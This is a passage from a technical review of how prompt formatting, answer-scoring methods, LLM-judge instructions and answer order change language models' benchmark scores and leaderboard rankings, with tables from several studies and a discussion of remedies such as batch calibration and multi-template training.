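Two earlier studies suggest that switching to written answers can matter a great deal by itself. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the most probable letter differed from the answer Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote on 51.4 percent of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by the probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared four models in the same way:

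| Model | First-token probability | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |

Gemma moved from last place to second, while Mistral's score hardly changed.

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* make such mismatches likely. Five of the twelve ask for the answer in a set form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the letter probabilities at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. The other seven end in a cue such as "Response:", after which a letter is a more natural start. Likelihood scoring can work well when the template suits it, as it did for the Qwen3 models that Guo and colleagues tested.

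Grading written answers doesn't guarantee stable scores either. Sclar and colleagues saw more large swings from single format edits when they graded generated text than when they used probabilities. However, they graded the text with automatic rules, so some of those swings may have come from misread answers.

NarrativeQA and MATH offer a cleaner test of the judge, because the rule and the judge both mark written answers. The NarrativeQA rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Replacing this rule with a judge made the ranking much more stable. The MATH rule extracts the final answer from a marked box, simplifies it algebraically and checks whether it equals the reference. This rule worked as well as the judge, and Hua and colleagues conclude that well-designed rules can be enough.

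But a rule that always rejects the same model's correct answers can give the same ranking under every template and still be wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They collected responses from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, asking each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. They then marked the same responses with patterns and with an LLM judge. People who checked 3,212 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 97.5 percent of them. The table shows how the patterns changed four models' scores and ranks relative to the judge.

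| Model | Multiple choice, points | Multiple choice, places | Mathematics, points | Mathematics, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | down 6.4 | −5.4 | up 4.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | up 1.3 | −30.4 | down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | up 6.2 | −11.8 | down 0.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | down 17.6 | −10.3 | up 2.8 |

Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the required line on multiple-choice questions, but its score fell because the text after "Final answer:" didn't exactly match the answer key. On mathematics questions, Llama-3 70B usually failed to write a line that the pattern could match, although the 8B model seldom had this problem.

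In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues marked mathematics answers with Math-Verify, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions. The scores were still 5 to 30 points too low for every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model they list, which makes the MATH result of Hua and colleagues look less general. One likely reason for the difference is that Hua and colleagues' MATH prompts included solved examples, which show a model how to present its answer, while the prompts in *BERT-as-a-Judge* had none.

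A model much smaller than a full LLM judge can also replace patterns. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one with only 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches the key. It agreed with the large judge on 98.5 percent of MMLU answers, compared with 88.1 percent for the patterns. Its training labels came from the large judge, so it may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

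### Answers that change even when people mark them

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark a sample of the answers against the key. The sample covered 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others. The table shows the share of questions on which all twelve answers were right or all twelve were wrong.

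| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where Gemma-2 was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other on 48 percent of the sampled questions. People read the answers, so a faulty answer-matching pattern can't explain this.

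A model has more chances to change its answer across twelve templates than across two, so the figure for any two templates is lower. The students' marks for GPQA Diamond have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 across templates. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and if *p* is the share of right answers, the marks for two randomly chosen templates differ on a share (1 − κ) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the questions. This share is largest when *p* is one half, where it is about 16 percent.

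Some of the changes come from wording rather than format. On MATH, the templates also used different solved examples, which could affect the answers more than the labels around the problem do.

Changed answers may not change the average score, because those that become right can offset those that become wrong. On ARC-Challenge, 14 percent of the sampled questions gave mixed results, but the standard deviation of Gemma-2's score was only half a point. Such small shifts can still reorder models with similar scores. Llama-3.1 and Ministral averaged 82.6 and 83.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, each with a standard deviation of about one point. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, one changed answer moves a score by half a point. Near-ties may therefore explain part of the low correlation of 0.50, but a leaderboard's order would still depend on the template.

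The evidence fits an explanation in which prompt formatting affects both how answers are read and, to a lesser extent, the answers themselves. The most extreme swings, such as Gemma-2's 65-point range, came mainly from the use of likelihood scoring to read the answer.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge is a language model with its own prompt, so an evaluator who uses one has another prompt to choose. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same average correlation, 0.96. But the choice of judge did matter for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. The researchers didn't test the effect of changing the judge's instructions.

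*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models used as judges change their answers when their instructions are reworded. The researchers gave 25 judges 880 items with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both asking for yes or no. They also repeated each version unchanged, since a judge may give different answers to the same prompt. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating to 99.8 percent of summaries when the prompt stayed the same and to 79.2 percent after rewording, a drop of 20.6 points.

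| Judge's task | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

The researchers treated anything under 2 points as too small to matter. After they accounted for similarities between models from the same developer, only the first two tasks clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its rating. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the effect fell to 7.4 points.

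The effect of rewording varied widely between judges on the same task. Rewording the question about correctness lowered agreement by 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B and 14.0 for Magistral Small. A small drop can also be misleading if the judge is erratic. When the researchers ran Haiku inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4 percent. The measured drop from rewording shrank to 12.4 points because Haiku already contradicted itself more often, which left less agreement to lose.

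Bellibatlu and colleagues present *JudgeSense* partly as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*, but it doesn't refute that paper. Their judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether a statement was true, while a judge with an answer key only has to compare two answers, which is easier and probably less sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* also doesn't rank the models that wrote the answers. If a new instruction made a judge stricter with every model to the same degree, the models' ranking would stay the same.

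Typing errors and line breaks in the judge's prompt can also matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions of seven judges. They estimated the underlying quality of each item and checked how tightly these estimates clustered within each rating. They counted a judge as inconsistent if this tightness varied by more than 10 percent between versions of the prompt. No judge was consistent on every criterion. For GPT-4o, the variation was 5 percent when it rated the relevance of summaries and 29 percent when it rated their coherence. The main results combine the three kinds of edit, so they don't isolate the effect of line breaks.

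### The order of two answers

Many evaluations have no answer key. Instead, a judge sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one, so the order of the answers is another format choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favored the answer shown first. This doesn't affect the results of Hua and colleagues, whose judge saw one answer at a time.

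Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of two answers could change which model won. They compared answers by Vicuna-13B, an open model, with those of two other models on 80 questions. The table shows how often Vicuna won.

| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna shown first | Vicuna shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
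| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna lost to ChatGPT almost every time Vicuna's answer came first and won by a wide margin when it came second, even though the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the decision. GPT-4's verdicts were stable only when Vicuna was clearly better than its opponent. They changed more often when GPT-4 gave the two answers similar scores, so order bias distorts the ranking most when the models are close and the ranking is already uncertain.

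The best current judges are much less biased by the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges on 439 requests, both by swapping the answers and by repeating the same prompt. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed at least 21 more.

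Order bias has returned in a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, which outputs a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all eight they tested, and the worst changed 24 more verdicts per 100. These models are likely to become more common because a typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much.

Other recent judges still strongly favor one position on some tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. In 908 comparisons its verdict depended on the order, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. But *Reliability without Validity* found that on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the same model chose the first answer about half the time, to within about 4 percentage points.

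Even the direction of the bias can change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini mostly favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it picked the answer shown first in a majority of repeated comparisons on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its results on another.

Repeating the same prompt won't reveal a judge's position bias. *Reliability without Validity* reported test-retest reliability above 0.95 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, yet the share of wins for the first position differed from one half by 12.5 and 19.2 points, respectively. Small judges can be very unstable when the order changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76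 percent for Llama-3-8B, though these figures include changes that repetition alone might have caused.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes. This doubles the number of comparisons and can discard most of the data. When ChatGPT compared Vicuna's answers with its own, only 14 of the 80 verdicts would have been kept.

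Averaging the judge's scores over both orders keeps more of the information. When Wang and colleagues did this and also had the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, agreement with the majority of three human markers rose from 44.4 to 58.7 percent for ChatGPT and from 52.7 to 62.5 percent for GPT-4. Individual human markers agreed with the majority 71.7 percent of the time on average. For typed decision models, averaging the probabilities removes the order bias by construction, and it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

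## Whether newer, larger or retrained models are less sensitive

Later models are partly cured of early models' sensitivity to separators and stray spaces, which affect the scores of the best commercial models much less than those of small open models. Typing errors still lower the scores of both. Within a family, the larger model isn't always less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and most training meant to make models robust raises the average score more reliably than it narrows the spread of scores across prompts.

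### Fifteen changes to a prompt

In October 2026, Romanou and colleagues published Brittlebench, which applies fifteen changes one at a time to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, missing function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces at random places |
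| Padding | Five quotation marks, five spaces or five line breaks at each end of the text |
| Additions | A persona for the model, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording |

Strictly speaking, only the padding and added spaces are formatting. The default typo setting is harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of an error.

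GPT-5 compared 2,400 original questions with versions that had typing errors or missing, merged or split words, to check that the altered questions could still be answered. It found five that had lost crucial information. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can break a question's logic, and deleting "of" can make a quantity ambiguous. GPT-5's judgments matched the human experts' 94 percent of the time.

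### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench also measures how often a model's answer to the same question changes between right and wrong. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first term is the variance between the questions' average scores, which is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. The second is the variance of each question's results across prompts, averaged over all questions. Here is an invented model with four questions and four prompts:

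| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

*V*<sub>prompt</sub> is the average of the last column, 0.094. *V*<sub>item</sub> is the variance of the four question averages, 0.156. They sum to 0.25, so the prompt's share is 37.5 percent. But the model scores 50 percent with every prompt, so its spread is zero. A large prompt share means that answers flip often, but it is weak evidence of how far the score moves or whether the model changes rank.

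In Brittlebench, the prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Those figures include the effects of typing errors and paraphrases, so the share due to formatting alone is unknown. Harsher changes to the prompt would also raise the share for every model.

Another problem is that Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. A model that answered questions 2 and 3 at random could produce the same table even if the prompt had no effect. They acknowledge this and treat *V*<sub>prompt</sub> as an upper limit on the prompt's effect.

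On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt accounted for over half of the variance. The researchers suggest that modern models now know about the same amount of the material, so robustness distinguishes them. But the calculation measures variance within each model before combining the models, so similarity between models can't raise the prompt's share. Guessing is a simpler explanation for GPQA, where the questions are very hard.

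### Padding and typing errors

The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks, in percent, without few-shot examples.

| Model | Original | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 70.0 |
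| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 34.2 |

The paper concludes that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, but its results show this for damaged words and not for padding. With damaged words, GPT-5 lost as much as the smallest open models and Claude somewhat less. The worst padding lowered the open models' scores by 5.4 to 21.6 points, Claude's by 1.9 and GPT-5's by 0.8. GPT-5's figure is uncertain because its results varied so much between benchmarks that the 95 percent interval reaches 10.9 points.

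Some of the largest drops probably come from misread answers, because the harness accepted only a letter inside an answer tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9 percent with quotation marks, and 10.7 percent when few-shot examples were also added. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so many of its replies must have lacked a readable answer.

Ten very different changes to the prompt, from spaces around punctuation to a free paraphrase, each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. Such similar drops could have a common cause unrelated to the changes, such as a difference between batches of runs, and only repeated runs of the original prompt could rule this out. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it reasons at length.

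Padding reversed the order of two models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With the original prompts, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1 percent and Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.8 percent. With padding, Qwen fell to 20.5 percent and Llama to 49.2 percent. Both original scores are low for models of this size, so here too the harness may have missed correct answers.

Damaged words had an even stronger effect on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, where Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran.

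### How often the ranking changed

The paper claims that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Each case is one benchmark with one change, and any swap counts, even between two models with almost equal scores.

The rank correlations better show how much the rankings changed. Averaged over benchmarks, they range from 0.63 for line breaks without few-shot examples to 0.97 for split words with few-shot examples. Among six models, swapping two neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving the first model to fourth place gives 0.66. Most of the changes therefore reordered the models about as much as a few neighbor swaps or fewer, while quotation marks and line breaks reordered them considerably more.

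Many of these swaps disappear when scores are averaged across the six benchmarks. Without few-shot examples, nine of the fifteen changes leave the open models' order the same, and the other six each swap one pair of adjacent models. Four of the six involve paraphrasing and put Llama-3.1-70B ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, which had led by 1.7 points. The other two involve padding, where quotation marks put Qwen3-4B ahead of Qwen3-8B and spaces put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-32B. Line breaks, which had the lowest correlation on single benchmarks, don't change the average order.

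Chance explains an unknown part of the 63 percent, because some of the benchmarks are small and the researchers did not report how often the order would change if they reran the same prompts. Chance is less likely to explain the changes in order when prompts are padded with spaces. Claude Opus 4.5 trails Qwen3-32B by 2.9 points on average with the original prompts and leads it by 4.0 when five spaces surround the text.

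### Reasoning, size and age

Reasoning in writing before answering made Claude only slightly less sensitive to prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues tested it with typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly (from 92.0 to 89.2 percent) and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first (from 93.0 to 90.6 percent). These scores are higher than those in the table partly because they leave out questions where the program could not extract an answer. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant, but in both conditions the changes increased the number of errors by about a third.

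Model size had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The worst padding lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 7.2 points, Qwen3-8B's by 16.5 and Qwen3-32B's by 5.4. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70B model lost about half as much as the 8B, although their MMLU scores varied by similar amounts when only the example delimiter changed. The newer Llama-3.3-70B lost less from padding than Llama-3.1-70B (6.7 points against 10.5) and slightly more from typing errors.

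Whether a larger model looks less sensitive to formatting can depend on how the evaluation harness reads its answers. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied separators, spacing, capitalization and option labels on 52 tasks, using the kind of format grammar that Sclar and colleagues introduced. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in percentage points.

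| Model | Likelihood scoring | Generation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 | 16.0 |

The largest model in each family is the least sensitive to formatting under likelihood scoring, but there is no such trend under generation scoring. The researchers recommend likelihood scoring, which seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding that it caused much of the instability in their tests. But the generated answers here had to match the answer key exactly after light cleaning, so a few extra words could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. An LLM judge might have removed much of the variation in the last column.

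Two much stronger models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, varied less across prompt formats. On ten of the tasks, their average spreads were 4.5 and 3.2 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both stronger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that scale improves robustness, but the models also differ in developer, training data and training method.

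Strong models may be less sensitive to formatting partly because they are more accurate. Xie, Liang and colleagues compared 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. They varied the wording rather than the format, but formatting likely follows the same pattern, because high accuracy limits how many answers can flip, as it does with option order.

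### Humanity's First Exam

Brittlebench's newest models date from 2025. For the models of late 2026, the clearest evidence on formatting comes from reordering answer options, which changed no more of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers than repeating the question exactly did. A newer benchmark, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests consistency more broadly. It gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

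The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeats and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4 percent, and the weakest of the smaller, faster models scored 18.6 percent.

Most of the fall for the top models follows from the stricter rule. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time, even if wording and layout had no effect on it. The selection of questions also matters, because an original question was included only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts.

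Formatting can explain only part of the remainder. The consistency score combines repeated questions with varied ones, and a variant with different objects changes the question itself rather than its format. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and misreading the picture is a more likely cause of those errors than formatting. The result shows that strong models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but it is weak evidence about how they react to prompt formats.

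### Remedies that narrow the spread and remedies that raise the average

A remedy can raise a model's average score without making the model less dependent on the prompt, so the table shows the two effects separately. The first four rows come from Seleznyov and colleagues, the next two from *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), and the last from a related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026).

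| Remedy | Sensitivity to the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 models | Higher on all 8 |
| Average the probabilities over several formats | Smaller spread on 4 of 8 models | Lower |
| Majority vote over several formats | Smaller spread in 19 of 20 tests | Almost unchanged |
| Fine-tune on varied formats | Smaller spread on 1 of 8 models, larger on 1 | Much higher |
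| Train on one template per batch | Worst scores rise on small models, but a large gap remains | Higher |
| Train on all of a question's templates in the same batch | Smaller spread, mainly because the best score falls | Usually higher |
| Merge conflicting training updates | Results on a question vary about half as much | Almost unchanged |

The first three leave the model itself unchanged, so an evaluator can apply them to other developers' models.

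**Batch calibration** corrects for a format that pushes a model toward one label on every question. For each label *y*, it subtracts the label's average log probability over a batch of *B* questions:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log P(y \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a format leads a model to give "yes" a probability of about 0.7 and "no" about 0.3 on most questions. On one question, "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.4. Since "yes" is less likely than usual for this format and "no" is more likely, the corrected answer is "no".

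Batch calibration needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It also works poorly when most correct answers share the same label, because it pushes the answers toward an even split between labels. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct for 90 percent of the questions, its performance fell more than that of any other method.

Averaging probabilities across formats raised accuracy in Voronov and colleagues' experiments but lowered it in this study, because a single bad format could pull the average down. A majority vote across formats is less affected by such outliers and doesn't need probabilities. It reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, while their accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

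If the instructions contain damaged words, a model can also clean them up first. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, found that this improved performance more than combining several outputs or further training. They tested edits to characters and words, so the result applies more to typing errors than to separators.

**Fine-tuning on varied formats** mostly taught the model the tasks rather than how to ignore formatting. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy improved only when the training data was similar to the test. With less similar data, accuracy fell below that of the original model given two examples in the prompt. Adding a penalty for giving different outputs in different formats led to lower accuracy and a larger spread than training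 on varied formats alone.

Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task. Their templates differ in wording as well as structure, and their score measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Training worked best when the examples were ordered so that each batch (the examples used for one update of the model) had only one template. Compared with training on one template per dataset, this raised the worst template's score from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B.

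It helped less on larger models, and several of the multi-template methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's worst score. With every method, a gap of 40 to 57 percent remained between the best and worst templates. Two more elaborate methods rarely beat the simple one. One rewards similar outputs for different templates, and the other rewards similar internal activity for prompts with the same meaning. The outputs and internal activity did become more similar in training, but the effect did not carry over to new tasks.

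The researchers looked for the cause in the training updates. Training on a template raises or lowers the model's parameters, and for 57 to 64 percent of parameters, the templates produced updates in conflicting directions. These updates partly cancel out when all of a question's templates are in the same batch, which may be why that method lowered the best scores.

Sadrieh tried to resolve the conflict with methods that find the direction in which most templates would move each parameter and apply only the updates that agree with it. On fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variance of the results on individual questions with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods raised accuracy without reliably reducing this variance. Steadier answers to individual questions help anyone using the model, but they don't necessarily mean a smaller spread.

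## Leaderboards recomputed under other formats

Several studies have varied the prompts or the way answers are read, and ranked the same models again each time. On MMLU, small edits to the text around a question hardly changed the order, while new option labels or a new way of selecting the answer changed it considerably. Closely ranked models often traded places. Models with a large lead usually kept it, but in one study, a setup that hid the answer options moved the eleventh of 12 models to first place.

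### Eleven models on MMLU

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open models, from phi-2 to Llama-2-70B, in more than 22 settings. They changed the order and labels of the options, the wording of the prompt, the method of selecting an answer, and the content of the few-shot examples. To select an answer, they tried comparing the probabilities of the four letters, the cloze style, and a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options but the harness compares the probabilities of their full texts.

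The table gives the Kendall correlation between the original MMLU ranking and the ranking after each change. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers the correlation by about 0.04.

| Change | Correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Put every correct answer at A | 0.45 |
| Put every correct answer at B, or at C | 0.53 |
| Put every correct answer at D | 0.85 |
| Cloze style | 0.53 |
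| Common symbols as labels ($, &, #, @) | 0.60 |
| Rare symbols as labels | 0.64 |
| Hybrid scoring | 0.71 |
| Shuffle whole option lines, labels included | 0.89 |
| Add very easy solved examples | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| End the prompt in "Correct Answer:" | 0.93 |
| Leave out the name of the subject | 0.96 |

(The paper describes its coefficient as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the values it prints match the ordinary Kendall correlation. The values for the shuffle and the last two rows follow from the scores in its appendix.)

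The last four changes each reversed one to three pairs. Leaving out the subject swapped only Yi-6B and Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had been 0.01 points apart. Yi-34B, which led by 8 points in the original ranking, stayed first after every change except the one in the top row.

Alzahrani and colleagues emphasize an eight-place shift, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rise from tenth to second when every correct answer is at B. Llama-2-7B moves even further when every correct answer is at A, rising from last place to first, 0.2 points ahead of Yi-34B. Both Llama models favor the letter where the correct answers were placed, and no evaluator would build a benchmark this way. Among the other changes in the table, the largest move is Yi-6B's fall from third to eighth in the cloze style. It also falls to seventh with rare symbols as labels. The researchers suspect that Yi-6B's training fitted the benchmark's usual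 style too closely, but they couldn't check because the training data is not public.

The cloze style reordered the models partly because it brought their scores closer together. It shrank the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores from 31.6 points to 8.9, so small differences in how the format affected each model were enough to reverse the order of many pairs. On ARC Challenge, where the cloze style is the default, switching to lettered options raised the average score by 18.6 points but reversed only four pairs.

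In the paper, shuffling the option texts lowered the correlation to 0.56 and moved Yi-6B from third to ninth, but these results are weaker than they look because the test used only three subjects with about 300 questions in total. Each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and many of the models' scores differed by less than that. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the options on all of MMLU, only one of 45 pairs of models changed order.

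The paper also reports that accuracy falls by 12 to 28 points when all the solved examples have the same correct letter. These figures compare scores on the three subjects with scores on all of MMLU, which is easier. Mistral-7B's accuracy changed by between −6.3 and +2.0 points relative to its own score on the same three subjects.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring because it reduces the models' bias toward particular letters. It may also make the ranking more stable. On the three subjects, the rankings before and after shuffling had a correlation of about 0.75 under hybrid scoring, compared with 0.56 when the harness compared letters. The sample is too small to confirm this, and the researchers say the method is not a complete solution.

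### Hundreds of versions of one instruction

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each task's instruction many times and removed the faulty versions by hand. This left about 240 versions per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For a third set, BIG-bench Lite, they used 7 to 12 human-written versions per task. They ran the main test on 16 open models and a smaller one on four OpenAI models.

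Most versions differ in wording, as when "excludes" becomes "lacks", so the study measures more than formatting. To summarize how well the rankings agree, it uses Kendall's *W*:

$$W = \frac{12}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}\,\Big[(R_1-\bar R)^2+\dots+(R_n-\bar R)^2\Big]$$

where *m* is the number of instructions, *n* is the number of models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks over all instructions, and *R̄* is the average of these sums. If every instruction gives the same ranking, the sums are as far apart as possible and *W* is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and *W* is close to 0. With hundreds of instructions, *W* is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between two of them.

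On the LMENTRY tasks, *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so two instructions often gave quite different rankings. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard and from 0.32 to 0.91 on BIG-bench Lite. The rankings on BIG-bench Hard may have been steadier partly because the researchers added an example of the expected answer format to every instruction there. They also tested only the 11 largest models on it.

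Rankings could differ much more between two individual instructions. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, the rankings from at least one pair of instructions had a negative Kendall correlation. But 240 instructions form almost 29,000 pairs, and each score came from 100 questions, so the worst pair would show poor agreement even if the instructions mattered little. *W* avoids this problem because it uses all the instructions.

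Mizrahi and colleagues also found that performance differed significantly between instructions in 21 of the 25 tasks. They tested whether some instructions suit the models better overall, so their test detects a format effect, as defined earlier, rather than an interaction.

Some of the rewritten instructions differed only in format, and these give the clearest evidence that format affects some models more than others. Adding "Q:" to LMENTRY instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 61 points for Minotaur, 56 for MPT-7B and 34 for Airoboros, but by at most 1 point for Vicuna, Falcon and the two Alpaca models. An evaluator who put "Q:" in front of every question would rank the first three models far too low, at least for users who leave it out.

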